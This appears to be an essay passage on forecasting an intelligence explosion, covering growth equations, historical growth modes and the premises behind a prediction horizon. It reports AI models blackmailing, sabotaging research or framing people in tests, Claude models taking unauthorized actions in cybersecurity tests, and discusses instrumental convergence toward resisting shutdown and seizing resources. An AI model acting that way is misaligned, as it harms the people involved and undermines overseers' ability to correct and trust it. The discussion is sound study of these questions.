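One equation covers most of the ways in which growth can speed up or slow down:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*^(1+*e*)

Here *x* is capability, d*x*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *k* sets the overall pace, and *e* measures returns. This *k* is a rate per year, not the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *k* · *x*^*e*. If *e* is 0, returns are constant and capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *e* is above 0, returns grow and the percentage rate rises with capability. If *e* is below 0, returns shrink and the percentage rate falls, though capability still rises.

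If *x* starts at 1, the solution is

*x* = (1 − *e* · *k* · *t*)^(−1/*e*),

or the exponential of *k* · *t* when *e* is 0. For positive *e*, the bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/(*e* · *k*), and *x* becomes infinite. Suppose that *k* is 0.5 a year:

| *e* | *x* after 1 year | after 2 years | after 3 years | after 8 years | Time to reach 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite at year 4 | 3 years |
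| 0.25 | 1.71 | 3.2 | 6.6 | infinite at year 8 | 4 years |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 55 | 5.5 years |
| −0.25 | 1.60 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 16 | 8 years |

Even very steep growth can be easy to forecast if the growth law is known. With *e* at 0.5, capability is 16 after three years and 1,600 after 3.9 years, and anyone who knew *k* and *e* could work out both figures in advance.

Forecasters have to estimate *e* from the past, and it is hard to estimate accurately from a short record. A small error in *e* can then lead to an enormous error in the predicted outcome. After one year, the four versions in the table lie between 1.60 and 1.78, and nobody can measure capability precisely enough to tell them apart. By year 8, one has reached 16, another 55, and the other two infinity.

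How much the error matters depends on the question. Estimates of when capability will reach 16 range from three to eight years, a much narrower spread than estimates of its level in year 8. Sandberg works through a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which machines join the community of AI researchers as computing gets cheaper. The effective size of that community becomes infinite after roughly four and a half years. If spending on AI is a hundred times lower, this takes about 21 and a half years, so a hundredfold error in the budget leads to less than a fivefold error in the predicted time.

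Forecasters can also get the form of the equation wrong. Sandberg gives two growth laws that look similar. In one, the percentage growth rate is 1 + log *x*, and in the other it is 1 + (log *x*)². Starting from *x* = 1, the first law gives 5.6 after one unit of time and the second gives 4.7. Half a unit later, the first gives about 33 and the second about 1.3 million. The second reaches infinity shortly afterward, while the first stays finite at all times.

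Economists disagree about the growth law even for quantities with decades of good records. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. Growth theory usually assumes that productivity rises by a steady percentage (*e* = 0). They found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it rises by steady amounts instead (*e* = −1). If productivity starts out growing at 2% a year, it gains 10.4% in five years under the exponential law and 10% under the additive one. After a century, it reaches 7.2 times its starting level under the exponential law and 3 times under the additive one. Jones and colleagues also report that the additive law gives useful long-term forecasts and the exponential one doesn't, so finding the right law helps with prediction.

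### What infinity in the equation means

When *e* is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes an early argument of this kind by Yudkowsky. In it, computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs as capable as humans do the research, then after two years they run twice as fast and need only one calendar year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

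An equation like this has a finite-time singularity, which means that its solution reaches infinity at a definite date. According to Sandberg's review, this happens when the rate of growth is proportional to the current level raised to a power greater than 1. In the notation above, *e* must be greater than 0.

Michael Kremer's 1993 model of world population, which Sandberg sets out, gets there from quite ordinary assumptions. Total output is

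*Y* = *Y*₀ · (*A* · *L*)^(1−*α*),

where *L* is the number of people, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* lies between 0 and 1, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as much. Kremer assumes that output per person stays at a fixed subsistence level, so population can grow only as technology improves. He also assumes that more people have more ideas and that new technology builds on old, which gives

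d*A*/d*t* = *B* · *L* · *A*,

with *B* a constant. Together these imply

d*L*/d*t* = *B* · ((1 − *α*)/*α*) · *L*².

This is the growth equation with *e* equal to 1. Population reaches infinity at a definite date, although the people in the model are no smarter than their ancestors.

Real population data once fitted such a curve well. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted one to nearly two thousand years of estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the paper's own error bound was five and a half years either way. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the equation implied that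 population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The day has passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, but the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's totals stayed fairly accurate until around 1993. A forecaster who checked only the totals would have kept trusting the equation for decades after growth stopped accelerating.

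Von Foerster doesn't seem to have expected an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, notes that the discussion in von Foerster's paper suggests that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population within bounds. Sandberg similarly interprets finite-time singularities in general as showing where a model stops applying, as they do in theories of gravity, and expects some factor that the model leaves out to become important before then. The model must therefore fail by the date of the infinity, but the equation doesn't show what will happen instead.

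A model by Rein Taagepera, also in Sandberg's review, shows why past data may not settle this either. It links population to technology and nonrenewable resources. While population is small and resources are plentiful, population follows the same kind of accelerating curve. What happens next depends on which limit people reach first. If resources run low, population levels off and probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, the acceleration continues until another limit takes effect. If population gets large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but always finite. During the early phase, the terms that determine which of these futures follows are too small to detect in the data.

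Some economists would rather exclude equations with a finite-time singularity. Sandberg cites Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who called a growth path plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and was never zero at a finite date in the past. Only *e* = 0 meets both conditions. With *e* = −0.25, for example, capability in the worked example is zero eight years before the start. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. An equation that fails in ten years may still be the best available guide to the next five.

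Adding randomness to the equation doesn't stop it from predicting infinite output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, since 10,000 BCE. The estimate of *e* was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. The fitted model gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never becomes infinite, even though, as Roodman says, infinite output conflicts with the laws of physics. That probability assumes the model is true. Roodman suggests two very different possible outcomes. Output may greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI, or the human system may collapse if growth undermines something it depends on, such as natural resources.

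Infinity can also be an artifact of the scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose ability climbs steadily from 0 toward 1, where 1 is perfect play. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − ability), its score goes to infinity as it approaches perfect play, even though the games are the same. Capability has no natural unit, so an estimate of *e* means little unless we specify what *x* measures.

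### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it was growing 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But if AI and people each did half, then a year later, at those rates, the AI half would have grown 25-fold and the human half by 4%, making the total about thirteen times as large.

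According to the paper, these trends will probably slow. The largest training runs, for example, can grow by an estimated factor of only about 10,000 more before they hit limits on electricity and other inputs, probably within a decade. More research effort also doesn't translate directly into more progress, and people have to measure how much it yields.

To show what such a decade would be like, the paper compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Forecasting ten years ahead in 1925 would have been as hard as forecasting a hundred, because a forecaster would have had to foresee nuclear weapons, the internet and the end of the European empires by 1935.

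How much worse the forecasts get depends on how errors build up. If they accumulate like the steps of a random walk, ten times as much progress makes the typical error about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10). If each mistake leads to further mistakes, as in chaotic systems, the error grows much faster.

Faster progress need not make forecasts worse if they are measured in progress rather than calendar time. Suppose a physicist estimates, when fission is discovered, that a bomb is five to ten years of ordinary research away. If research speeds up tenfold, the same estimate puts the bomb six to twelve months away. The physicist has to know about the acceleration to give the right date, but doesn't need to know anything more about bombs.

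This works perfectly only if everything speeds up together. Hutter describes a simulated world in which the inhabitants and their surroundings run faster by the same factor. The inhabitants wouldn't notice, and their forecasts would be as good as ever by their own clocks. People outside would see events speed up until they could no longer follow them. They could record events and study them in slow motion for a while, but they would fall further and further behind, and they would learn only about what had already happened.

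In the scenario that Forethought's paper describes as likely, some things speed up much more than others. Mathematics and computer science can advance through reasoning and simulation, while drug development has to wait for slow experiments. People's thinking hardly speeds up, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. The paper describes a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology from 1925 to 2025 advances as it did but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the version where everything happens ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

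Uneven acceleration therefore makes forecasting harder, even after changing the units of time. If weapons arrive ten times faster but treaties don't, events happen in a different order, and the past is a worse guide to that order. But whatever stays slow remains easier to predict. If a century of progress took ten years, then barring a catastrophe or a dramatic advance in medicine, most adults alive at the end would have been alive at the beginning, and would have kept many of the same habits and loyalties. That isn't true of an ordinary century, so forecasting those ten years should on the whole be somewhat easier than forecasting an ordinary hundred.

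### Forecasting a change in the growth rate

Extrapolation fails when the growth law changes, but forecasters can try to predict the change. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried this with two million years of estimated world output, adapted from a series by the economist Brad De Long. He found that three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit the record well. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the first period, every 900 years in the second and every 15 years in the third, according to figures Hutter quotes from Hanson's later work. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" that another mode might begin within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

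The pattern would have helped a forecaster somewhat before the Industrial Revolution. Growth was about 280 times faster under farming than under hunting. A farmer who knew this and expected the next jump to be just as large would have predicted a doubling time of about three years. The actual doubling time was 15 years, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of five, but much closer than assuming that the doubling time would stay at 900 years. However, no farmer had these data, and nothing in them indicated that a jump was coming.

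Two jumps are very few to generalize from, and small choices change the forecast a lot. If the next jump is as large as the one from farming to industry, a factor of 60, the new doubling time is three months. If it is as large as the one from hunting to farming, the new doubling time is 20 days. Sandberg reports doubling times from Hanson's statistical fit of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry, which change those results to 16 days and 9 days respectively. Hanson's own forecasts varied too. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list post from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years.

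The record may not contain separate modes at all. According to Sandberg, Hanson also tried a single curve that rises to infinity, and it fitted less well. But in Roodman's plot of world output, one such curve fits well enough that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like slight departures from it. Estimates of prehistoric output are too rough to settle the matter. Under Hanson's reading, a new mode would settle into steady exponential growth, whereas under Roodman's, growth would keep accelerating until the model failed. Both readings make faster growth more likely than it seems from the past century alone, but neither shows what a faster economy would produce.

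### How short a forecast can be and still be useful

The weak horizon claim compares forecasts over the same number of years, so compression supports it. If smarter-than-human minds make technology advance ten times faster, ten-year forecasts about technology and whatever depends on it will probably be clearly worse than before. But the strong explosion claim doesn't say how fast the loop runs. Speed therefore links an explosion to a horizon only if the explosion is fast in calendar time and forecasts get worse as more change happens in the period they cover. The second condition is plausible for most subjects. It also applies to rapid progress by ordinary minds, so speed could make forecasts worse before anything smarter than a human exists.

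Speed alone doesn't establish the strong claim. If progress were ten times faster, forecasting one year ahead would be about as hard as forecasting ten years ahead is now, and people already use ten-year forecasts to plan pensions and power stations. If it were a thousand times faster, forecasting the next nine hours would be about as hard as forecasting the next year is now. At any finite speed, people could still forecast as well as they do now, but over a shorter period.

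Extreme speed could still make accurate forecasts useless by leaving people no time to act on them. A parliament that takes two years to pass a law can't use a forecast of the next nine hours. This is the best argument from speed to the strong claim, but it applies only to plans made after the forecast. People can also decide in advance what to do if something happens, as stock exchanges do with rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. To write such a rule, an exchange needs to know that prices might fall that far, but not when.

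Fast growth can even make some long-range forecasts easier. Suppose that capability in the worked example follows the equation until it reaches a ceiling of 1,000. If *e* is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, capability reaches the ceiling before year 8, so a forecaster who knows the ceiling can predict the level in year 8 without knowing *e* more precisely. Growth is slower if *e* is anywhere from −0.25 to 0, but the level in year 8 is then harder to forecast because it could be anything from 16 to 55.

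## Can there be an intelligence explosion whose outcome is foreseeable?

Superior minds and rapid change each make some forecasts worse, but neither is enough to get from the strong explosion claim to the strong horizon claim. An argument that goes the whole way needs four premises:

1. The explosion yields a superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence largely determines what happens in the world.
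3. Nobody can know its goals in advance.
4. Nothing else constrains the result enough to allow useful prediction.

If all four premises are true, humans can predict nothing useful about what follows. Premise 1 is part of the strong explosion claim. The rest are bridging premises, because a claim about capability does not determine who runs the world, what they want, or what the laws of physics let them do. A counterexample needs only one premise to fail in a way that lets people predict something useful.

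In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Michael Nielsen proposed that we can predict something if we have reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 US presidential election, but the information available beforehand justified giving a Clinton win a very high probability. By this undemanding standard, the strong horizon claim needs premises 3 and 4 to hold almost without exception. For the weak claim, it is enough that a superintelligence's goals are harder to know than the goals of whoever was in charge before, and that other constraints don't compensate for this.

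### A future fixed by its creators' values

In his comment in the same discussion, Bostrom describes a scenario in which premise 3 fails. A superintelligence would have technology advanced enough to make the world match its values, which would come from the people who created it. To predict what happens after the explosion, we would mainly have to work out what those people will value.

Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. A forecaster begins by listing the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. Once events are on the track to an attractor, they continue until they reach it.

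The forecaster can predict some things about the outcome without knowing which track the world will take. Suppose there are five possible tracks, all equally likely, and people are still alive at the end of four of them. Then the probability of human survival is 80%, and the forecaster can rule out any end state that none of the five tracks leads to.

This is Vingean uncertainty on a cosmic scale. Nobody today can say what values will govern the world in a thousand years, because values drift and power changes hands. If a superintelligence permanently imposed one known value, the distant future would be easier to foresee in outline than it is now. The track hypothesis therefore contradicts the strong horizon claim, and for some long-range questions it could contradict the weak one too. The weak claim would still hold for how the world gets to that end state.

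Bostrom admitted that someone who knew which value would win might still not know much about the future. It could be hard to compute which physical structure maximizes a given value. If the value is total pleasure, nobody knows how to work out which arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Someone could therefore predict that the universe will contain as much pleasure as possible without knowing whether it will contain cities or planets. That prediction is still useful to people deciding whether to build the machine.

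The hypothesis also assumes that the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. In 1998, Bostrom thought they would fail only if someone made a serious mistake. He found it plausible that a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but hard to imagine why anybody would build one. By 2014 he was much more worried, and saw the outlines of an argument that existential catastrophe was the default outcome.

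### Does training fix an AI's goals?

Developers can write down the values they want an AI to have, as Anthropic does in a document it calls a constitution, but they still have to train the model until it behaves accordingly. Premise 3 fails if someone can tell in advance what goals the training will produce.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations, mostly using older Claude models. In one test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Two other tests let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the average rate of misbehavior across the three tests was 22%.

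Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training material was conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Although these were quite unlike the tests, they worked as well as a set of imitation tests 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behavior.

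These results are encouraging for the track hypothesis, since training on the reasons for good behavior carried over to unfamiliar situations. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later rounds of training. But Kutasov and colleagues call several of their findings surprising and say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They learned how the training had generalized by testing the finished models. If developers have to test a model to find out how it will behave, they didn't know its goals in advance, and they can't test a superintelligence before one exists.

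They also found that models gave different answers when asked "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", even after training on the constitution. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. If a model has learned to describe a character without fully adopting it, a forecaster who knows the character's values may be wrong about the model's behavior.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that developers can correct a fault they already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about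 faults nobody has thought of, or about a machine that differs from today's models by far more than a factor of five.

Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A machine with bad goals would be just as predictable as one with good goals if people could find out what they were. But Lindsey expects it to become harder to find problems by reading what models write, since newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. The team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

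Some failures at least belong to familiar types. In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which evaluators had deliberately run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies before, so a forecaster who had read those descriptions could have expected trouble of roughly this kind, without knowing where it would occur.

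An explosion would make the problem harder because each AI would help to build the next. If each of 20 generations had a 95% chance of passing on its goals intact, the original goals would have about a 36% chance of surviving all 20. The odds might improve with each generation, since more capable machines may be better at designing successors that share their goals, but someone has to get the early generations right first. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones.

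People can therefore predict fairly well how a trained model will behave in situations like those its developers have tested, but much less well how it will behave elsewhere. An intelligence explosion in which the creators know the superintelligence's goals is a coherent possibility, but current evidence doesn't show that we will get one. The evidence does suggest that we would have some but not complete knowledge of those goals, and even partial knowledge counts against the strong horizon claim.

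### Subgoals that most goals share

Even without knowing a superintelligence's final goal, a forecaster might be able to predict some of the steps it would take to reach it. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to cure diseases would both achieve more if they stayed switched on and had more computers. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to pursue subgoals like these, and Bostrom later called the idea instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of shared subgoals is preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

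If the thesis is right, premise 4 is false even if premise 3 is true. People wouldn't know the superintelligence's ultimate goals, but they could still make a very useful prediction, that it would resist being switched off and compete with them for energy and materials.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, both point out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates two claims. The first is that having resources would help an agent achieve most goals. The second is that most agents are therefore likely to pursue resources. Only the second predicts what a superintelligence will do, and the first can be true without it. Gallow observes, for example, that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

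To test that claim, Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that gives every possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds the agent likes more. He then supposes that the desires are random and asks whether the agent is more likely than chance to choose some kinds of action over others. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favor each. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, would waste time by hoarding resources.

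Gallow finds that the agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its desires unchanged, and toward choices that give it more choices later. As an example of the last bias, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where the agent can pick any of three other outcomes. If its desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, so it takes the second door three times out of four. Staying switched on or gathering resources keeps more choices open in some decisions but not all, and Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

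One reply is that pursuing these things would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us, so it would be more willing to pursue them. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about its desires. His answer works for some downsides but not for the risk of failure, which is lower for a more capable agent whatever it wants. For example, Gallow would be more likely to try to become a billionaire if he could reliably do it in an afternoon.

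A more basic limitation is that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random. Gallow accepts this but sets it aside because Bostrom's argument starts from the premise that we don't know the goals. Companies will probably build machines for large, long-running projects, where extra resources are more useful than they are for fetching milk. Training might also produce goals that limit how far a machine will go to get resources. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that an AI may want power but not enough to destroy humanity for it, much as states seek power without destroying every competitor.

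Even the subgoal that Gallow keeps is in dispute. According to Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose that a machine wants to count stars until noon, when it switches to wanting to count trees. After noon it neglects the stars, but it no longer has the goal of counting them, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. A reply quoted on LessWrong's page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that people will probably build AIs that judge the whole future by their present standards. In symbols, such an agent maximizes

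E[Σ*ₜ* *V*₀(*sₜ*)],

where *sₜ* is the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ is the agent's standard of value now, and E means the expected value. Switching to trees would lower this sum, so the agent would avoid it. The reply gives three reasons to expect such machines: humans are roughly like this, current AIs seem to be a bit like it, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that are not.

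This dispute also matters to the track hypothesis, which assumes that a superintelligence stays on its track. The reply seems strong enough to defend that assumption, since a forecaster needs to know only what kind of agent people will build, not what rationality requires of every possible agent.

Sharadin (2024) raises another difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin doesn't think the existing accounts lead to the conclusion that AI would be dangerous. On one such account, promoting a goal means raising the probability that the agent will achieve it.

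The critics have weakened the prediction without eliminating it. A forecaster who puts the probability that a superintelligence will gather resources at 70% rather than 99% still has a reason to protect power stations. If any such expectation is justified, the strong horizon claim is false. This doesn't refute the weak claim, because we can't infer from shared subgoals what the machine will do with the resources.

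### What physics and competition rule out

Some limits apply to a superintelligence whatever it wants. A century after it starts to expand from Earth, it can't have reached a star more than 100 light-years away, because nothing travels faster than light. In 1998, Bostrom made the bolder prediction that a superintelligence would send out a spherical wave of colonization at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the wave would be 50 light-years out after a century. But this prediction also assumes that the superintelligence has some use for distant matter, so every doubt about instrumental convergence applies to it.

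Nielsen pointed out that people can discover new limits without knowing what technologies are coming. In 1982, two groups of physicists showed that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Another example, from computer science, is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding a logic circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit, which can be exponentially larger than the description. Researchers have proved that no efficient conventional algorithm solves every case, so a smarter programmer won't find one.

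Nielsen conceded that limits like these are "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions. Knowing that a superintelligence can't copy quantum states doesn't help a family decide where to live. Energy limits are more informative because they bound how much a superintelligence could build or compute in a given time, so a government could at least plan for the worst case.

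Competition might constrain society more directly. Bostrom argued that if there were many independent agents after the singularity, economics would predict some of their behavior, although he suspected there might not be. For example, if rival AIs sold the same service and none could shut the others out, the price would fall toward the cost of the computing needed to provide it, whatever the sellers' goals. A single superintelligence with no rivals would face no such pressure, so a forecaster would have to know its goals to predict what it would do.

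Constraints of this kind can refute the strong horizon claim if they narrow the possibilities enough to affect somebody's decisions. They do little to refute the weak claim, because the speed of light and the laws of supply and demand already applied to human civilization. Human civilization also had many limits of skill and patience that a superintelligence would remove, so the future would have fewer constraints than before.

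### An explosion that stops early or spreads slowly

Premise 1 fails if the feedback loop stops before it produces a superintelligence. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three loops: AI improves AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. They estimate how far each could increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

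| Loop | Possible growth in effective compute | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹³-fold | about three months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | a further 10⁶-fold | many months to produce a new stock of chips |
| Chip production | a further 10⁵-fold, and another 10⁹-fold with all the sun's energy | years to build new factories |

If the recent relationship between compute and capability continued, the software ceiling would allow about four jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Four such jumps from machines that could already do all AI research might well lead to superintelligence. The ceiling would then limit the superintelligence's ability until somebody built better chips, but people would still have to find out what its goals were.

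The loop might also slow down long before it reached the ceiling. Davidson and colleagues report an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software performance, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If we call this number *r*, count all research effort so far, and assume that research effort is proportional to capability, the exponent in the growth equation is

*e* = 1 − 1/*r*.

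That gives an *e* of about 0.17 for the central estimate, −1.5 for the bottom of the range and 0.72 for the top. Growth accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% if AI also designs the chips, and 90% if all three loops run, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

If the loop fades when machines are only slightly better than people, the weak explosion claim is true and the strong one is false. Human experts could follow most of what the machines did, so the strong horizon claim would fail, and the weak one might too. The weak explosion claim therefore doesn't entail a horizon. The case doesn't show the same for the strong explosion claim, because no strong explosion happens in it.

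Even if the strong explosion claim is true, the effects of superintelligence could spread slowly through the economy, which would make premise 2 false for a time. The philosopher Max More argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would need money and cooperation to change the world, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations. Businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains began to appear, because they first had to redesign how they worked. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The delay would give forecasters evidence to use, because if new factories take years to build, what they will make next year depends largely on construction that people can already see.

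This defeats the strong horizon claim for as long as the delay lasts. It may also defeat the weak claim for forecasts that don't extend beyond the delay. But the argument is weaker if the superintelligence can do without human cooperation or can persuade people to hurry. More himself made an exception for the case where advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrive first.

Nielsen described a version in which the superintelligence never takes over. He wrote that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. A superintelligence might occupy a niche that humans don't use, much as people and bacteria both dominate the Earth in different senses. At the extreme, its growth could stay inside computers, as in Hutter's simulated world, and have little effect on anyone outside. Human affairs would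 then remain, in Nielsen's words, "as predictable -- or as mercurial -- as before", and for those affairs even the weak horizon claim would be false.

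## Can the future become unpredictable without an intelligence explosion?

In the argument from the strong explosion claim to the strong horizon claim, the explosion matters only because it produces a superintelligence. A superintelligence from any other source would make the future equally unpredictable to humans if the same bridging premises held.

### A superintelligence without a runaway

Suppose that people spend decades building a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. That work includes designing AI, so the system can design a better machine, as Good expected. But its builders may already have found the easy improvements. If each improvement leads to another only half as large, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to just twice the first one.

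In the 1998 discussion, Robin Hanson gave reasons to think self-improvement might fade like this. Students learn how to learn, but they also learn the most valuable things first, so the benefit of more schooling eventually shrinks. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), because the design work got harder as the engineers got better. Max More added that humans have always had human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists still haven't worked out how to raise it. His point is good evidence about machines that only equal us, but weaker evidence about a machine already far better than those scientists.

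In this story the strong explosion claim is false, but the weak one is true, because feedback doubled the gain. Both are false in a stranger story, where the builders had no help from AI, and the system seizes power when they switch it on and ends all AI research, including its own, so no AI ever helps to improve AI. (If the weak claim is about what would happen if AI did help, we can add that its help would have made no difference.) This story is very unlikely, partly because AI already helps with AI research, but it is coherent, and the humans in it might have no idea what will happen next. The strong horizon claim therefore doesn't entail the weak explosion claim, so no version of the horizon claim entails any version of the explosion claim.

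This is the kind of unpredictability Vinge meant, because superhuman minds cause it. Without such minds, he wrote in 1993, we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

People would have time to study a superintelligence that stays the same. After 30 years they would have a long record of its decisions and might be fairly good at guessing the next one. In an intelligence explosion, a better mind would replace it before anyone had learned much about it.

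How much people could learn by studying a superior mind depends on how it is superior. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman". At a million times human speed, it would live through a year of thought every 32 seconds. People could understand any of its plans, but usually too late. A "strongly superhuman" mind would be better in some deeper way than speed, and Vinge doubted that a lesser mind could match it by running faster. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. People might likewise learn little about a strongly superhuman mind, even after decades of study.

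### Steady progress that looks sudden

Smarter-than-human minds could also arrive without any acceleration. In the model that Sandberg calls "linear takeover", human intelligence is a constant *X* and machine intelligence is

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *t*,

so machines gain the same amount, *b*, every year. But people notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it. If a machine's apparent intelligence is exp(*Y*), the exponential of its real intelligence, then steady progress looks like a sudden jump.

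Suppose machines start at 0 and gain one unit a year, and humans are at 10. The last two years before machines catch up account for 20% of the real progress but 86% of the apparent progress. The machines also don't stay near our level for long. Sandberg quotes Vinge's joke that computers will probably be as smart as humans one day, "but only briefly". In this example, if all humans fall between 9.5 and 10.5, a machine goes from the bottom of the human range to the top in a year.

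The crossing looks sudden in this model because progress is measured poorly. Anyone with a good scale could draw a straight line through the early results and predict the date of the crossing years ahead. The horizon comes instead from machines being smarter than us after the crossing, and prediction gets harder only gradually as they pull further ahead.

A rule that Vinge imagined in his 1998 replies to his critics would lead to linear growth of this kind. Under this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so if hardware power doubles every two years, software improves by a fixed amount every two years. Vinge offered the rule as a reason why machines might still not equal us in 2050. But software improving at this steady rate would eventually pass any fixed level if hardware kept doubling. Progress would accelerate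 if smarter machines made hardware double faster, so a linear takeover also requires that machines do little to speed up their own progress.

### Enhanced people and networks

The other routes in Vinge's 1993 essay were networks, brain-computer interfaces and biology. He called improving human thinking through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it was probably a much easier route than AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

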